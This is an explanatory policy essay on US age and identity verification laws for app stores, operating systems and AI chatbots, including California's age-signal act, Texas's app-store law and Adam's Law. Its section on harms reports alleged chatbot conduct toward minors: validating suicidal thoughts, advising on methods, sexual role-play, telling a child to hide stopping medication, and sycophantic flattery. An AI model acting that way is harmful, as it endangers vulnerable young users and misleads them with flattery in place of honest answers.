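# Age and identity verification laws as a means of controlling access to AI

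## Age checks, identity checks and where they can be placed

Age and identity verification laws require companies to check a person's details, usually their age and sometimes their name, before letting them use a product. Shops have long done this for alcohol and tobacco. Legislators have applied the same idea online to pornography, gambling and social media, and since 2025 several US states have extended it to app stores, phone and computer operating systems, and AI chatbots. Some AI companies also voluntarily ask for government ID before giving customers access to certain capabilities. In June 2026 the US government ordered one AI company to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, which requires a way to tell who is a foreign national.

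Age and identity checks can involve several companies. For example, when a 14-year-old gets a phone from her mother and installs a chatbot app on it, more than one company could be in a position to know that she is 14.

When a mother sets up a phone for her 14-year-old daughter, she may enter the girl's birth date or her own, or leave the girl to do it. According to Apple's *Helping Protect Kids Online* (2025), the company requires a Child Account, which gives a parent control over settings and downloads, only for children under 13 in most places, though it offers one up to 18. The girl may well have an ordinary account with whatever date somebody typed. Apple, or Google on an Android phone, holds that date, whether or not it is correct, when she opens the app store.

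The developer of the chatbot app starts without knowing the girl's age. It can ask her or request the information from her phone. Apple (2025) announced a feature that lets an app receive a child's age range, designed to work only if a parent agrees. The developer may not have built the model that writes the replies. Many developers pay an AI company for access and send it their users' messages through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). The AI company then receives the 14-year-old's messages without dealing with her directly. A cloud provider rents out the computers the model runs on. If the girl opens the chatbot's website in a browser instead of using the app, the app store plays no part.

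*Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), a policy brief from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, splits age assurance into three steps: assessing the user's age, signaling the result to the service, and enforcing the protections or restrictions that follow. One company can do all three, or several parties can divide them. For example, a mother might assess her child's age, Apple might signal it to a chatbot developer, and the developer might enforce restrictions such as switching off romantic role-play.

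Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026), in *Age Assurance Online*, a technical assessment from the same institute, distinguish two kinds of enforcement. Safer defaults give minors a modified version of a general service, such as social media or an AI chatbot, while blocking denies them access. They expect minors to try harder to get around a block than to get around defaults that barely change the service.

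### What each kind of check proves

Age assurance is the umbrella term for all methods of establishing a user's age or age range. These methods run from asking users their age to inspecting a passport, and they differ a good deal in what can be concluded from a successful result.

The weakest method is self-declaration, in which the user or a parent states an age and nobody checks it. Rescorla and colleagues rate its accuracy as high if the user is honest, but evasion as easy. Its main advantage is that everybody can do it. An age signal, the age bracket that an operating system or app store sends to an app, can be based on self-declaration alone. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a law firm's guide to California's Digital Age Assurance Act, notes that the act does not require the operating-system provider to verify the age that the account holder enters. An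 app that receives the bracket "13 to under 16" may therefore be relying on an unverified statement.

Age estimation infers an age from a face, behaviour or account data, with a margin of error. A facial system takes a selfie or short video and produces a probability distribution over ages. The Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), the trade body for firms that sell these checks, told California legislators that the average error from a selfie had fallen to about a year and a half. The figure appears in *AB 1043* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that became the California act. Because of this error, an operator who wants to exclude people under 18 typically sets the pass mark well above 18, and the AVPA gave 23 as an example. A 19-year-old who looks 19 would then fail and have to prove her age some other way.

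A threshold of 16 makes the difficulty worse for the girl in the example, because she is only two years below it, not much more than the average error. Estimating age from behaviour has the separate weakness that there is no behaviour to analyse on the day she installs the chatbot.

Age verification confirms an age against a document, a database or a trusted credential. The international standard, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), defines it as calculating age from a verified date or year of birth, and requires that the identity document be genuine, current, unrevoked and held by the right person. The last condition is the hardest to check remotely, because a fake or borrowed licence can still show a clear birth date. Checks against commercial and government records can also wrongly reject people who are old enough, and Rescorla and colleagues cite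 reported rates above 10% for this error.

ISO has a third category, age inference, for verified facts that imply an age indirectly. Where banks issue credit cards only to adults, having one suggests that a person is an adult, though a child may have borrowed a parent's.

Verifying minors is difficult because many of them have no government ID. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that for thresholds below 18, a parent's consent or declaration will often be the most practical option. But checking a parent is also difficult, because confirming that someone is over 18 doesn't confirm that they are the child's parent.

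Identity verification confirms which person a user is, usually by having software compare a live selfie with the photo on a government ID. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, borrowed from banking rules, also screens the customer, for example against sanctions lists. Verifying identity with a passport normally reveals the user's age as well, but an ISO standard that treats age as one attribute of identity notes that a company can often establish age without learning who the person is. In one of the standard's examples, a digital wallet on a phone computes a cryptographic proof that its owner is over 18 and sends only that proof.

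### Four questions that people run together

"Verification" can mean checking how old a user is, who they are, what they are entitled to, or whether they are a person at all. A rule that chatbots must treat minors differently requires only the first check, but a company may carry it out by collecting ID, which also identifies the user.

Entitlement covers attributes such as nationality and profession, and knowing who someone is does not establish either. A US driving licence establishes a name and birth date but is not generally proof of citizenship, so a company cannot use it to tell which customers are foreign. Ordinary ID also does not show that its holder is a security researcher or a virologist, so a company needs an employer, a professional register or another third party to vouch for the applicant. Passports do show nationality, so a nationality check tends to include an identity check.

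Checking that a user is a person used to mean filtering out crude automated accounts. Identity verification often includes a liveness test, which looks for signs that a face on camera belongs to somebody present and not to a photograph. This shows only that a person was there during the test. Afterwards, the verified person can hand the account to an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as browsing, buying or sending messages on someone's behalf. Software then operates the account, though it acts for a person with an age, a name and a nationality. Some proposals would check for personhood separately, using a personhood credential that would prove its holder is a real and distinct person without disclosing which one.

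### Where a check can sit

A company can check only the information it can see, and that information differs across the six places where a check can be placed.

| Place | What its operator can see | What its operator cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Website | What a visitor does on the site, and a rough location from the internet address | The age of a first-time visitor, or the real location of one who disguises it |
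| App | What the user does inside the app, and any age signal the phone supplies | Whether that signal is true, and what the user does elsewhere |
| App store | The account, its recorded age and the apps it downloads | What happens inside an app after installation, and anything on the open web |
| Operating system | The age entered at setup, the installed apps and usually the device's location | Who is holding a shared phone, and what a given app feature is for |
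| AI company's account or API | The messages to the model, its replies and the paying customer | The people who use another firm's product built on the API |
| Cloud provider | Who rents the computers, and how much computing they use | As a rule, what the customer runs on them and for whom |

The differences in the third column explain much of the disagreement over placement. Winecoff and Cooper stress that an app store or operating system can only allow or block a whole app. A parent might want a teenager to have an app's family messaging or schoolwork tools but not its other features, and only the app's developer can arrange that. A chatbot is a fairly extreme case, because homework help and intimate conversation happen in the same text box.

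The web is the other large gap. New America's *App Stores vs. Platforms* points out that a user can avoid an app-store check by using a browser. Moving the check to the operating system helps less than one might expect. Rescorla, in Educated Guesswork's *How not to mandate device-based age assurance*, describes three things a device can do: filter content itself, refuse to install or run apps rated for another age group, or tell apps the user's age range and let them act on it. He thinks the first works poorly, because software cannot reliably recognise forbidden material and other software can evade the filter. Refusing to run an app makes little sense for a browser, because the same browser opens both pornography and encyclopaedias. A website can act on the user's age range only if the site and the browser share a protocol for passing the range along.

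A website that runs its own check usually hires a specialist firm to do it. A state's law applies to the website only for users in that state, and a visitor with a VPN (virtual private network, which routes traffic through a computer elsewhere) can appear to be somewhere else. Phones can determine location more reliably, since the operating system can normally work out where the device is.

Fewer companies can check a user's age or identity when the AI model is open-weight, meaning that anybody can download its parameters and run it without its maker's involvement. If a user rents computers to run the model, the cloud provider may be the only company left that could do a check. A user with a powerful enough home machine doesn't need a cloud provider either.

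### Why lawmakers turned to the device

The current run of US state laws began with age checks on individual websites. All Tech Is Human's *The Promise and Limits of Device-Level Age Attestation* traces it to Louisiana, which in 2022 required ID checks on pornographic sites. Texas, Arkansas, Mississippi and others followed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the approach. If every service must check for itself, users must show their documents to "potentially dozens of platforms", as California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection puts it in *AB 1856* (2026), and each platform then holds sensitive data that it could lose. Compliance was also uneven. BSI, the British standards body, cites OECD research on 50 online services aimed at children, only two of which systematically checked age when a user opened an account. Businesses could also benefit from not knowing a user's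 age. In its 2025 analysis, the California committee noted that the state's limits on selling minors' data applied only where a business actually knew the user's age. The committee saw an age signal from the device as a way to supply that knowledge and remove the excuse.

The other cause was a dispute among the companies over who should check ages. In November 2023 Meta's head of safety, Antigone Davis, called for a federal law requiring app stores to get parents' approval when teenagers under 16 download apps. A parent could then verify a teenager's age once, when setting up the phone, she argued in *Parenting in a Digital World Is Hard. Congress Can Make It Easier* (Davis, 2023). Winecoff and Cooper attribute much of lawmakers' interest in the idea to lobbying by service providers, Meta above all. Apple objected in February 2025, comparing the idea to a mall demanding a birth date from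 everyone heading for the food court instead of having the shop that sells alcohol check IDs. The next month Ghanem (2025), in *Google’s legislative proposal for keeping kids safe online*, accused Meta and others of trying to "offload their own responsibilities" onto app stores, and proposed sending age signals only to apps that need them. Utah enacted an app-store law that same month, as Fortune's *Google and Apple will have to verify kids’ ages when downloading apps* (2025) reported. Both Google and Meta endorsed California's version, which relies on a declared age, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks' *Google, Meta Among Tech Leaders and Child Advocates Voicing Support* (2025). In June 2026, Meta's *Why Social Media Bans Alone Can’t Solve the Age Verification Dilemma* (2026) listed five states with some form of app-store age law: Texas, Utah, Louisiana, Alabama and California.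 The Supreme Court has since left the Texas law in effect while litigation continues, as Cobler and Nguyen (2026) reported in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*. California's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Alajaji (2026) in *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*.

### What people want the checks for

Proposals to use these checks for AI have three aims. Legislators want chatbot companies to recognise minors, especially on companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. AI companies, and lately the US government, want to control who can use the most capable models, either by opening restricted capabilities only to vetted users through trusted-access programmes or by barring some nationalities outright. Some researchers and companies want AI agents to carry proof of the person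 they act for, so that someone is answerable for what the agents do.

People who favor one of these uses often oppose another. Some of the disagreement is about whether the checks stop the people they are meant to stop or mainly inconvenience those who answer honestly. Some is about how much the checks can cover, since anybody can download an open-weight model. Privacy advocates ask what adults give up when they must prove their age or identity to use a general-purpose tool, and US courts have to decide when such a requirement burdens lawful speech. The companies still disagree about who should do the checking. AVPA, whose members sell checks to services, says device-level and service-level checks complement each other and wants services to keep clear duties. Meta wants the app store to do the checking.

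## What the app-store and operating-system laws require

Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's privacy blog, divides the state laws passed since 2025 into two groups. Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama regulate app stores, while California, Colorado and Illinois regulate operating-system providers. In the first group, app stores must verify ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app. In the second, operating-system providers only have to ask for an age and pass it along, and parents get no say over downloads.

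### California: a declared age that every app must request

The California Legislature's *AB-1043 Age verification signals* (2025) created the Digital Age Assurance Act, which becomes operative on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended parts of it through AB 1856, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. The steps below follow the amended text.

When someone sets up an account on a new device, the operating-system provider must show a screen that requires the account holder to enter the age or birth date of the device's primary user. The act defines the account holder as an adult, or as the parent or guardian of a user under 18, so legislators evidently expected parents to enter this information for their children. However, the act doesn't require the provider to confirm that the person entering it is a parent. Although the bill's title includes the words "age verification", the system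 relies on self-declaration. The IEEE Standards Association's *California's Online Age Verification Bill* notes that nobody has to upload government ID or scan their face.

The provider then converts the age into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. An app receives the bracket, not the birth date, and the provider may send only the minimum information the act requires. The brackets match those in the state's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

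The developer has to request the signal when a user downloads and launches an app. The request can go to the operating system or to the app store, which must get the signal from the operating system and pass it on. Every developer with an app in a covered store has to do this, so the developer of a calculator app must request an age bracket too. The act covers stores for computers as well as phones.

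Once the signal arrives, the act treats the developer as having "actual knowledge" of the user's age range, even if the developer ignores the signal, so the developer can't claim ignorance because it never asked. *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, also advises developers to check whether an "under 13" signal from an app store brings them under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, the federal law on collecting data from children under 13.

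The California act requires developers to use the age signal "to comply with applicable law", but it doesn't itself require them to treat a 14-year-old differently from an adult. Any protection therefore comes from other statutes, including the newer laws on chatbots. An app that has no legal duties towards minors can receive a user's age bracket without changing anything. An earlier version of the bill had provisions on parental controls, but the Senate removed them.

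If a developer has "clear and convincing information" that a user's age differs from the signal, it must use that information instead. The act gives the example of an account holder who has told the developer the age of somebody using a subaccount, as a parent might when creating a child's profile on a streaming service. It doesn't make clear whether a user telling a chatbot that she is in seventh grade would meet this standard. The question matters to chatbot developers because users tell chatbots a great deal about themselves.

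Only the attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one. A developer that negligently failed to request the signal for 10,000 California children could owe up to $25 million. But a company that makes a good-faith effort to comply isn't liable for a signal that turns out to be wrong. If a 14-year-old sets up her own phone and enters a 1990 birth date, she has broken no rule in the act. The phone's operating-system provider can lawfully pass on "18 and over", and the developer can normally rely on it.

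The act applies more readily to the developer of a chatbot app than to the AI company that supplies the model. A "developer" is whoever owns the app or controls its hosting in the store, and an AI company that only sells access to its model does neither. The developer may not share the age signal with a third party for a purpose the act doesn't require, so it would have trouble justifying forwarding a user's age bracket to its model supplier. It can still use the bracket itself, for instance by sending the model stricter instructions for minors.

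### What the 2026 amendments changed

Part of AB 1856 fixes an ambiguity in the 2025 act, which defined a "user" as a child even though one of its four age brackets was for adults. This made it unclear whether an adult's device should send an age signal at all. The new text drops that definition and refers to the device's primary user. A family tablet therefore sends the same age signal no matter who is holding it, and companies aren't liable when someone other than the primary user uses it.

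The amendments also narrow what a developer is presumed to know. Under the 2025 text, a developer that received a signal from one phone was presumed to know the user's age across every platform and point of access of the app. AB 1856 limits this presumption to places where the user can create or log in to an account. If the 14-year-old uses a chatbot app on her phone and later logs in to the chatbot's website from the same phone, the developer is still presumed to know her age bracket. The developer is not presumed to know the age of somebody who opens the website without logging in.

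Two of the new provisions limit misuse of the system. A company covered by the act may not prompt users to change their recorded age, which would have been an easy way to get teenagers recorded as adults. Nobody may request a signal unless the act or another law requires them to, so an advertiser cannot collect age brackets just because they are available.

The open-source exemption has drawn the most interest from programmers. Many versions of Linux are free and maintained by volunteers, often without any central account for users to set up. *Illinois Just Told Every Operating System to Start Reporting Your Kid's Age*, an article on the Linux news site It's FOSS, notes that the California and Colorado proposals both originally made no concession for such systems. Under the amended California text, anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute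 and modify it does not count as an operating-system provider. The exemption depends on the licence, so companies can qualify as well as volunteers. Operating systems with no account setup feature also don't have to collect an age.

The act's definition of an operating-system provider contains an exemption, but its definition of a developer doesn't. The developer of an app in a covered store still has to request a signal that an exempt operating system may be unable to send. The act doesn't say what the developer should assume about a user when no signal arrives.

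An April 2026 version of the bill would have gone much further. According to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations, it added "a parallel age-signal framework for browsers and websites" already required by law to verify ages. A browser would have passed on the user's age bracket much as a phone does to an app. EFF (2026), the digital-rights group, objected that this would greatly increase the privacy and security risks of a law that no court had yet tested. The Senate removed the framework, which left the browser gap open, and EFF withdrew its opposition in July but said it still had fundamental concerns.

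### Texas: verification and a parent's permission

Texas's *App Store Accountability Act* (SB 2420, 2025) has been enforceable since 28 May 2026, when a federal appeals court lifted an order blocking it while the litigation continues. It uses the same age brackets as California's law but imposes quite different duties.

When someone in Texas creates an app-store account, the store must verify the person's age bracket by a "commercially reasonable method". Even a 50-year-old opening a new account must show that she is an adult, whereas in California she would type in a birth date. The Texas statute doesn't define "commercially reasonable", but it protects a store that applies widely adopted industry standards consistently and in good faith. This allows a document check and perhaps age estimation, but presumably not an unverified statement of age.

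If the person is under 18, the store must link the account to a parent's account. It must verify that the parent is an adult and has legal authority to make decisions for the child, though legal authority is harder to verify than age.

The parent must then approve each download, purchase and in-app purchase. A store that accepts blanket consent for several downloads breaks the law. Before asking for consent, the store must show the parent the app's age rating, the reasons for that rating, what personal data the app collects and how the developer protects it. The law makes narrow exceptions for emergency services and for nonprofit organisations that run admissions tests. An ordinary chatbot needs permission like any other app, even if a student wants it for homework.

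Developers must give each app, and each item sold inside it, a rating that fits one of the four brackets, and explain the rating. They must build a system that uses the store's information to confirm a user's bracket and a parent's consent. They must also notify the store before a significant change, such as collecting a new type of data, adding advertisements or materially altering what the app does. The store must then ask the parent for consent again. Adding a romantic companion mode to a homework chatbot would very likely require new consent, because it would change the app's function and probably its rating. The statute gives no guidance on whether replacing the underlying model with a far more capable one would count as a significant change.

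The Texas statute requires less once a parent has consented. A parent can approve an adult-rated app for a 12-year-old, because the age rating is only informational, and the developer doesn't have to turn on any special protections for a teenager. JD Supra's *Alabama Becomes the Fourth State to Enact An App Store Accountability Act* notes that Utah and Louisiana, unlike Texas, require developers to apply any age-related safety features and defaults they have created. Under the Texas law, developers may use the age information only for safety, age restrictions and legal compliance, and must delete personal data from the store once they have completed the check. A developer that relies in good faith on the store's information isn't liable if it is wrong, and the statute has no equivalent of California's rule that a developer's own better information overrides the age signal.

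A violation counts as a deceptive trade practice. The attorney general can enforce the law, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026) explains that private lawsuits are possible only through the state's general statute on such practices.

### The same app in Sacramento and Austin

Suppose that in February 2027 two 14-year-olds, one in Sacramento and one in Austin, each get a new phone and try to install the same companion chatbot.

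In Sacramento, the girl's mother enters the girl's real birth date when setting up the phone. The girl finds the chatbot in the app store and downloads it without asking anyone, since California law doesn't require parental consent, though the family may have chosen to turn on parental controls. When she opens the app, its developer requests the age signal and receives "13 to 15". The law now treats the developer as knowing that she is under 16, and the developer has to follow whatever California law requires for minors on that kind of service. Her mother may never find out about the app. If the girl had set up the phone herself and claimed to be 19, the developer would have received "18 and over" and offered her the adult version.

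In Austin, a 14-year-old girl shouldn't be able to pass as 19 just by saying so, because the app store has to verify the age of anyone opening an account. Once it has established her age, the store verifies that her father is an adult with authority over her and links her account to his. He gets a request that names the chatbot and gives its rating and the reasons for it. If he refuses, she can't install the app. If he agrees, the developer learns that she is a "younger teenager" with consent and lets her use the app. Whether the developer then turns off romantic role-play depends on its own policy or on some other law. If she wants to buy a premium character a week later, the store must ask her father again.

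Both girls can avoid the system by opening the chatbot's website in a browser. The Austin girl can also avoid it by downloading the app on a laptop, because the Texas statute covers only stores that distribute apps to mobile devices. The outcome could also be different if either girl had received her phone two years earlier, since the laws treat existing accounts less strictly.

### Utah, Louisiana, Alabama and Colorado

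Utah, the first state to pass an app-store law, has delayed most of it until 6 May 2027. Amendments in 2026 removed the state's power to enforce the law, leaving only a private right of action, which lets individuals sue. The trade association that had sued to block the law then dropped its case because there was no longer a state enforcer to sue. Loeb & Loeb (2026), a law firm, notes that the same amendments extended age verification to existing accounts. They also clarified that developers must seek fresh consent for new advertisements but not for routine interface changes.

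Louisiana has delayed its law until 1 July 2027. The attorney general enforces the law, which is the only one of the three enacted in 2025 that doesn't allow private suits. The 2026 amendments generally let developers rely on the store's signals about age and parental consent without checking for themselves. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, both Utah and Louisiana require parental consent the first time a minor opens many preinstalled apps, which could affect AI assistants that come with the device.

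Alabama's law starts on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's, and largely copies Louisiana's. Unusually, it has the attorney general write rules on how stores should verify age, so Alabama may be the first of these states to officially define an adequate check.

Colorado followed California's approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Age Attestation on Computing Devices* (2026), which the governor signed in June, requires an operating-system provider to ask for a birth date, an age or an age bracket at account setup. It covers only providers that run a commercial app store for other developers' apps or preinstall one. An app requests the age signal when a user first launches it or creates an account. Colorado kept the broad rule on knowledge that California has since narrowed, so a developer that receives a signal from one device is treated as knowing the user's age on every platform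 of the app. The maximum penalties are the same as California's. The law takes effect on 1 July 2028, and providers have until the start of 2029 to offer the age screen on older devices.

Illinois legislators passed a similar bill on 1 June 2026 that also sets default protections for minors on social media. Ungovr's *Illinois* (2026), an entry in a tracker of such laws, reported in July that the governor had pledged to sign the bill and that its provisions would begin on 1 January 2028. Inside Privacy listed it alongside the Colorado law in August.

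| State | Who collects or checks the age | Declared or verified | Parent's consent to downloads | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Operating-system provider | Declared | No | Attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado | Operating-system provider | Declared | No | Attorney general | Starts 1 July 2028 |
| Texas | App store | Verified | Yes, each time | Attorney general, and private suits through the deceptive-practices statute | In force since 28 May 2026, appeal pending |
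| Utah | App store | Verified | Yes | Private suits only | Most of it starts 6 May 2027 |
| Louisiana | App store | Verified | Yes | Attorney general | Starts 1 July 2027 |
| Alabama | App store | Verified | Yes | Attorney general writes the rules on verification | Starts 1 January 2027 |

The table takes the word "verified" from the statutes. Whether the stores' methods would meet the stricter definition in the previous section will depend on what regulators and courts accept as reasonable.

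### What Apple and Google have built

In practice, these laws depend mostly on what Apple and Google show users on screen. Morrison Foerster's client note *Texas App Store Law Takes Effect After Fifth Circuit Stays Preliminary Injunction* reports that the app stores have released interfaces and guidance to help developers comply.

Apple introduced the age-range feature described earlier, which it calls Declared Age Range, before any state required it to. The feature lets parents decline to share a child's age range, which is hard to reconcile with the California act. The act requires developers to request the age bracket and operating-system providers to supply it, and it has no provision for a parent to refuse.

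Apple told developers in October 2025 that people opening new accounts in Texas would have to confirm whether they were 18 or older. Anyone younger would have to join a Family Sharing group, in which a parent or guardian approves downloads and purchases. Apple also complained that the law would make people hand over sensitive information just to download a weather app. Google's Play Age Signals interface gives developers a user's age range and whether a supervising parent has approved the app. It can also return an unknown status, which leaves the developer with roughly the same information as before the law.

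The largest practical difference between the states is probably how they treat existing accounts. Nearly everyone who owns a smartphone already has an account, and the Texas duty to verify arises when an individual "creates an account". A Texan who opened one in 2024, even a teenager who lied about her age, may therefore go unchecked for years. Alabama gives app stores until 1 October 2027 to verify older accounts and get consent for those held by minors, and Utah's amended law also covers older accounts.

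For devices set up before 2027, California gives operating-system providers until 1 July 2027 to offer a screen where the account holder can enter the primary user's age. New devices must require an answer, but older ones need only allow it, so a family that dismisses the prompt may leave the phone without an age signal. Developers whose apps were already on those devices must request a signal by the same date if they have updated the apps since the start of 2026. Unless Apple and Google go further than the law requires, the act may take several years to reach most teenagers, as they replace their phones.

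### Brazil and the bills in Congress

The closest foreign counterpart is Brazil's Law 15.211 of 2025, a child-protection law often called the ECA Digital, which took effect in March 2026. It combines parts of both American models. App stores and operating systems must take proportionate and auditable measures to establish a user's age or age range, and must be able to send apps an age signal through a secure interface. Minors need a parent's consent to download apps. Because Apple and Google have to build for Brazil's large market, much of the technology that American states want will exist regardless of what happens to any one state's law.

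Members of Congress have proposed national versions of both models. The Parents Decide Act (H.R. 8250), which Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced in April 2026 with Representative Elise Stefanik as a cosponsor, would put age checks in the operating system nationwide. The federal App Store Accountability Act, which Senator Mike Lee and Representative John James introduced in 2025, follows the Utah and Texas laws in requiring app stores to verify age and obtain parental consent. A single national rule would appeal to developers who would otherwise have to follow different state laws, but whether to rely on declared or verified ages would remain contentious.

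Neither bill has become law. Inside Privacy reported in August 2026 that the House and Senate still differed significantly on children's online safety and that it was unclear whether any of the pending bills would advance in their current form. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it and start over in committee. The California and Alabama laws take effect two days earlier.

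## The case for device age signals to protect minors from chatbots

California's age-signal act requires app developers to request a user's age bracket but leaves it to other laws to protect the users identified as minors. For chatbots, that law is SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, the same day he signed the amendments to the age-signal act. Its short name is Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who wrote the age-signal act, co-wrote SB 1119 with two other legislators.

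### The harms behind the laws

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, lists eight cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to suicide, self-harm or violence. According to the complaint in the Raine case, ChatGPT validated the boy's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking help from his family and advised him on methods. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, died in November 2023 after months on Character.AI, a service whose users talk to invented characters. Her family alleges in a lawsuit that the characters encouraged her isolation and held sexual conversations with her.

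Sewell Setzer died in February 2024 at age 14. He had been spending several hours a day with a chatbot that told him to "come home" in their last conversation, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. His family's lawsuit against Character.AI ended in a settlement, so no jury decided how much the chatbot was to blame. Most of what the public knows about the other cases also comes from one side's court filings.

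In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to 13 AI companies about chatbot conversations that parents had reported. In one, a chatbot posing as a 21-year-old tried to convince a 12-year-old girl that she was ready for sex. In another, a chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed mental-health medication and how to hide this from the parents. The attorneys general called such conversations "more widespread and far more graphic than any of us would have imagined".

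Chatbots can also do harm in less shocking ways. Developers train them partly on human ratings, which tend to reward agreement, so chatbots learn to tell users what they want to hear, a habit known as sycophancy. The committee cites a 2026 study in *Science* in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people's answers did. A friend may at least argue with a teenager who confides a dangerous idea. The committee also cites an early 2025 report by Minnesota's attorney general that about half of teenagers had used companion chatbots and 11% used them daily. The committee acknowledges that many users get comfort from companion chatbots.

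Bereaved parents have campaigned for these laws. Matthew and Maria Raine said that powerful chatbots "were unleashed on our kids with vastly inadequate protections", in a statement included in *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York read out a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had told a chatbot, but not his parents, that he intended to harm himself. Representative Sean Camacho, a sponsor of Colorado's law, said that as a parent he found it "unsettling" that unchecked chatbots could endanger children, according to Colorado House Democrats' *Signed! AI Chatbot Protections Bill* (2026).

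### Why the sponsors want the phone to supply the age

A chatbot company mostly sees text, and a 13-year-old's questions can look much like an adult's. California's first chatbot law, SB 243 of 2025, gave minors a few protections, including a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures against sexually explicit material. These applied only when the company offering the chatbot knew that the user was a minor, so companies again benefited from not knowing.

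AB 1064, another California bill from 2025, would have barred companies from giving minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviour. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors' use, and he asked for a bill that would let young people use AI safely. An age signal partly answers that objection, because a company that knows which of its users are 14 can give them a restricted version without changing the one adults use.

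The sponsors prefer a signal from the device because entering an age once at setup replaces many checks, and no app sees an ID document. Padilla's office calls the signal "privacy protective". If each chatbot company ran its own check, it could collect ID from people who already tell its chatbot about their health, relationships and low moods.

### How Adam's Law uses the signal

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), gives an operator a choice between determining each user's age and giving every user the protections meant for children.

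An operator that chooses to determine users' ages must do so under the age-signal act. For a chatbot app on a new phone, the signal is enough. If the operator can't determine age that way, which will happen most often in a browser, it must meet the standard in California's 2024 law on social-media feeds. *Adam's Law*, a law firm's guide (Eichen and Leong, 2026), explains that this standard requires the operator to have "reasonably determined that the user is not a minor".

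The state attorney general proposed rules for that standard in May 2026 and is due to finalise them by the end of the year. As proposed, they allow facial age estimation, government ID and cryptographic proofs of age, but not self-declaration. An unchecked age typed into a phone is enough to use a chatbot's app, but a 40-year-old may have to scan her face to use the same chatbot in a browser. Someone who has already used the app can avoid this by logging in to the website, because the developer then counts as knowing her age there too. The stricter standard therefore applies mainly to people who use only the browser, and companies may well start steering them towards the app.

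An operator can apply the children's defaults to all users, but this restricts adults too. The defaults turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and its push notifications, and limit use to an hour at a stretch and two hours a day. The operator may not change them for anyone unless it has actual knowledge that the person is not a child, so an adult who wants a third hour must still have her age established. The operator of a small service whose customers rarely stay long might accept this, but the operator of a large general-purpose chatbot seems unlikely to.

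A company can also exclude minors altogether. It must then determine users' ages and publish how it does so, but it avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and independent audits required of operators that admit children. This may be the cheapest option for a company with few teenage customers. Excluding minors is also close to the result that led Newsom to veto the earlier bill.

### What a child's age bracket triggers

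An operator that admits minors must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, flattering the child excessively or telling the child to hide the conversations. If the operator determines that a child is in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent, if this wouldn't put the child at serious risk, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The operator may not use what a child says in a chat to target advertising.

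These rules cover more than apps sold as companions because they define a chatbot by what it can do. Eichen and Leong expect the definition to include some general-purpose chatbots. Scope has been disputed in many states. McQue (2026) reported in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies have pressed for wording that exempts some of their key products.

The signal's age brackets fit some of the duties. Parents must be able to shut off a chatbot for a child under 16, and the rules on memory loosen at 16, just after the "13 to 15" bracket ends. But the signal does not identify the parent. Only a parent may change a child's default settings, through a linked account, and the law gives no method for confirming that the linked adult is a parent. A 14-year-old could try to open the parent account herself.

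Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Unlike the age-signal act, Adam's Law also lets families sue when a child suffers actual harm because an operator neglected certain duties, including crisis support and the limits on what a chatbot may say.

### A gap in the first half of 2027

The duty to determine ages begins on 1 January 2027. The protections for children, the limits on advertising and the risk assessments begin on 1 July 2027. The first audits are due in 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

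Adam's Law repeals the duties that SB 243 imposed for known minors and does not delay the repeal. So on a plain reading, between January and July operators must find out which users are children but have almost no chatbot-specific duties towards them. They must still maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content for all users, and general consumer-protection law still applies.

Apple and Google have until 1 July to offer an age screen on devices set up before 2027, so many older phones may send no signal until then. Read literally, Adam's Law holds an operator that gets no signal to the stricter standard, even inside an app. Some adults could therefore have to scan their faces in the spring, though a typed birth date would be enough by the summer.

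### New York, Colorado and the GUARD Act

New York's law, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), restricts twelve "unsafe" features, including claiming to be human, stating personal opinions, flattering the user and bringing up personal matters that the user mentioned more than twelve hours earlier. An operator may not offer any of these to a New Yorker unless it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

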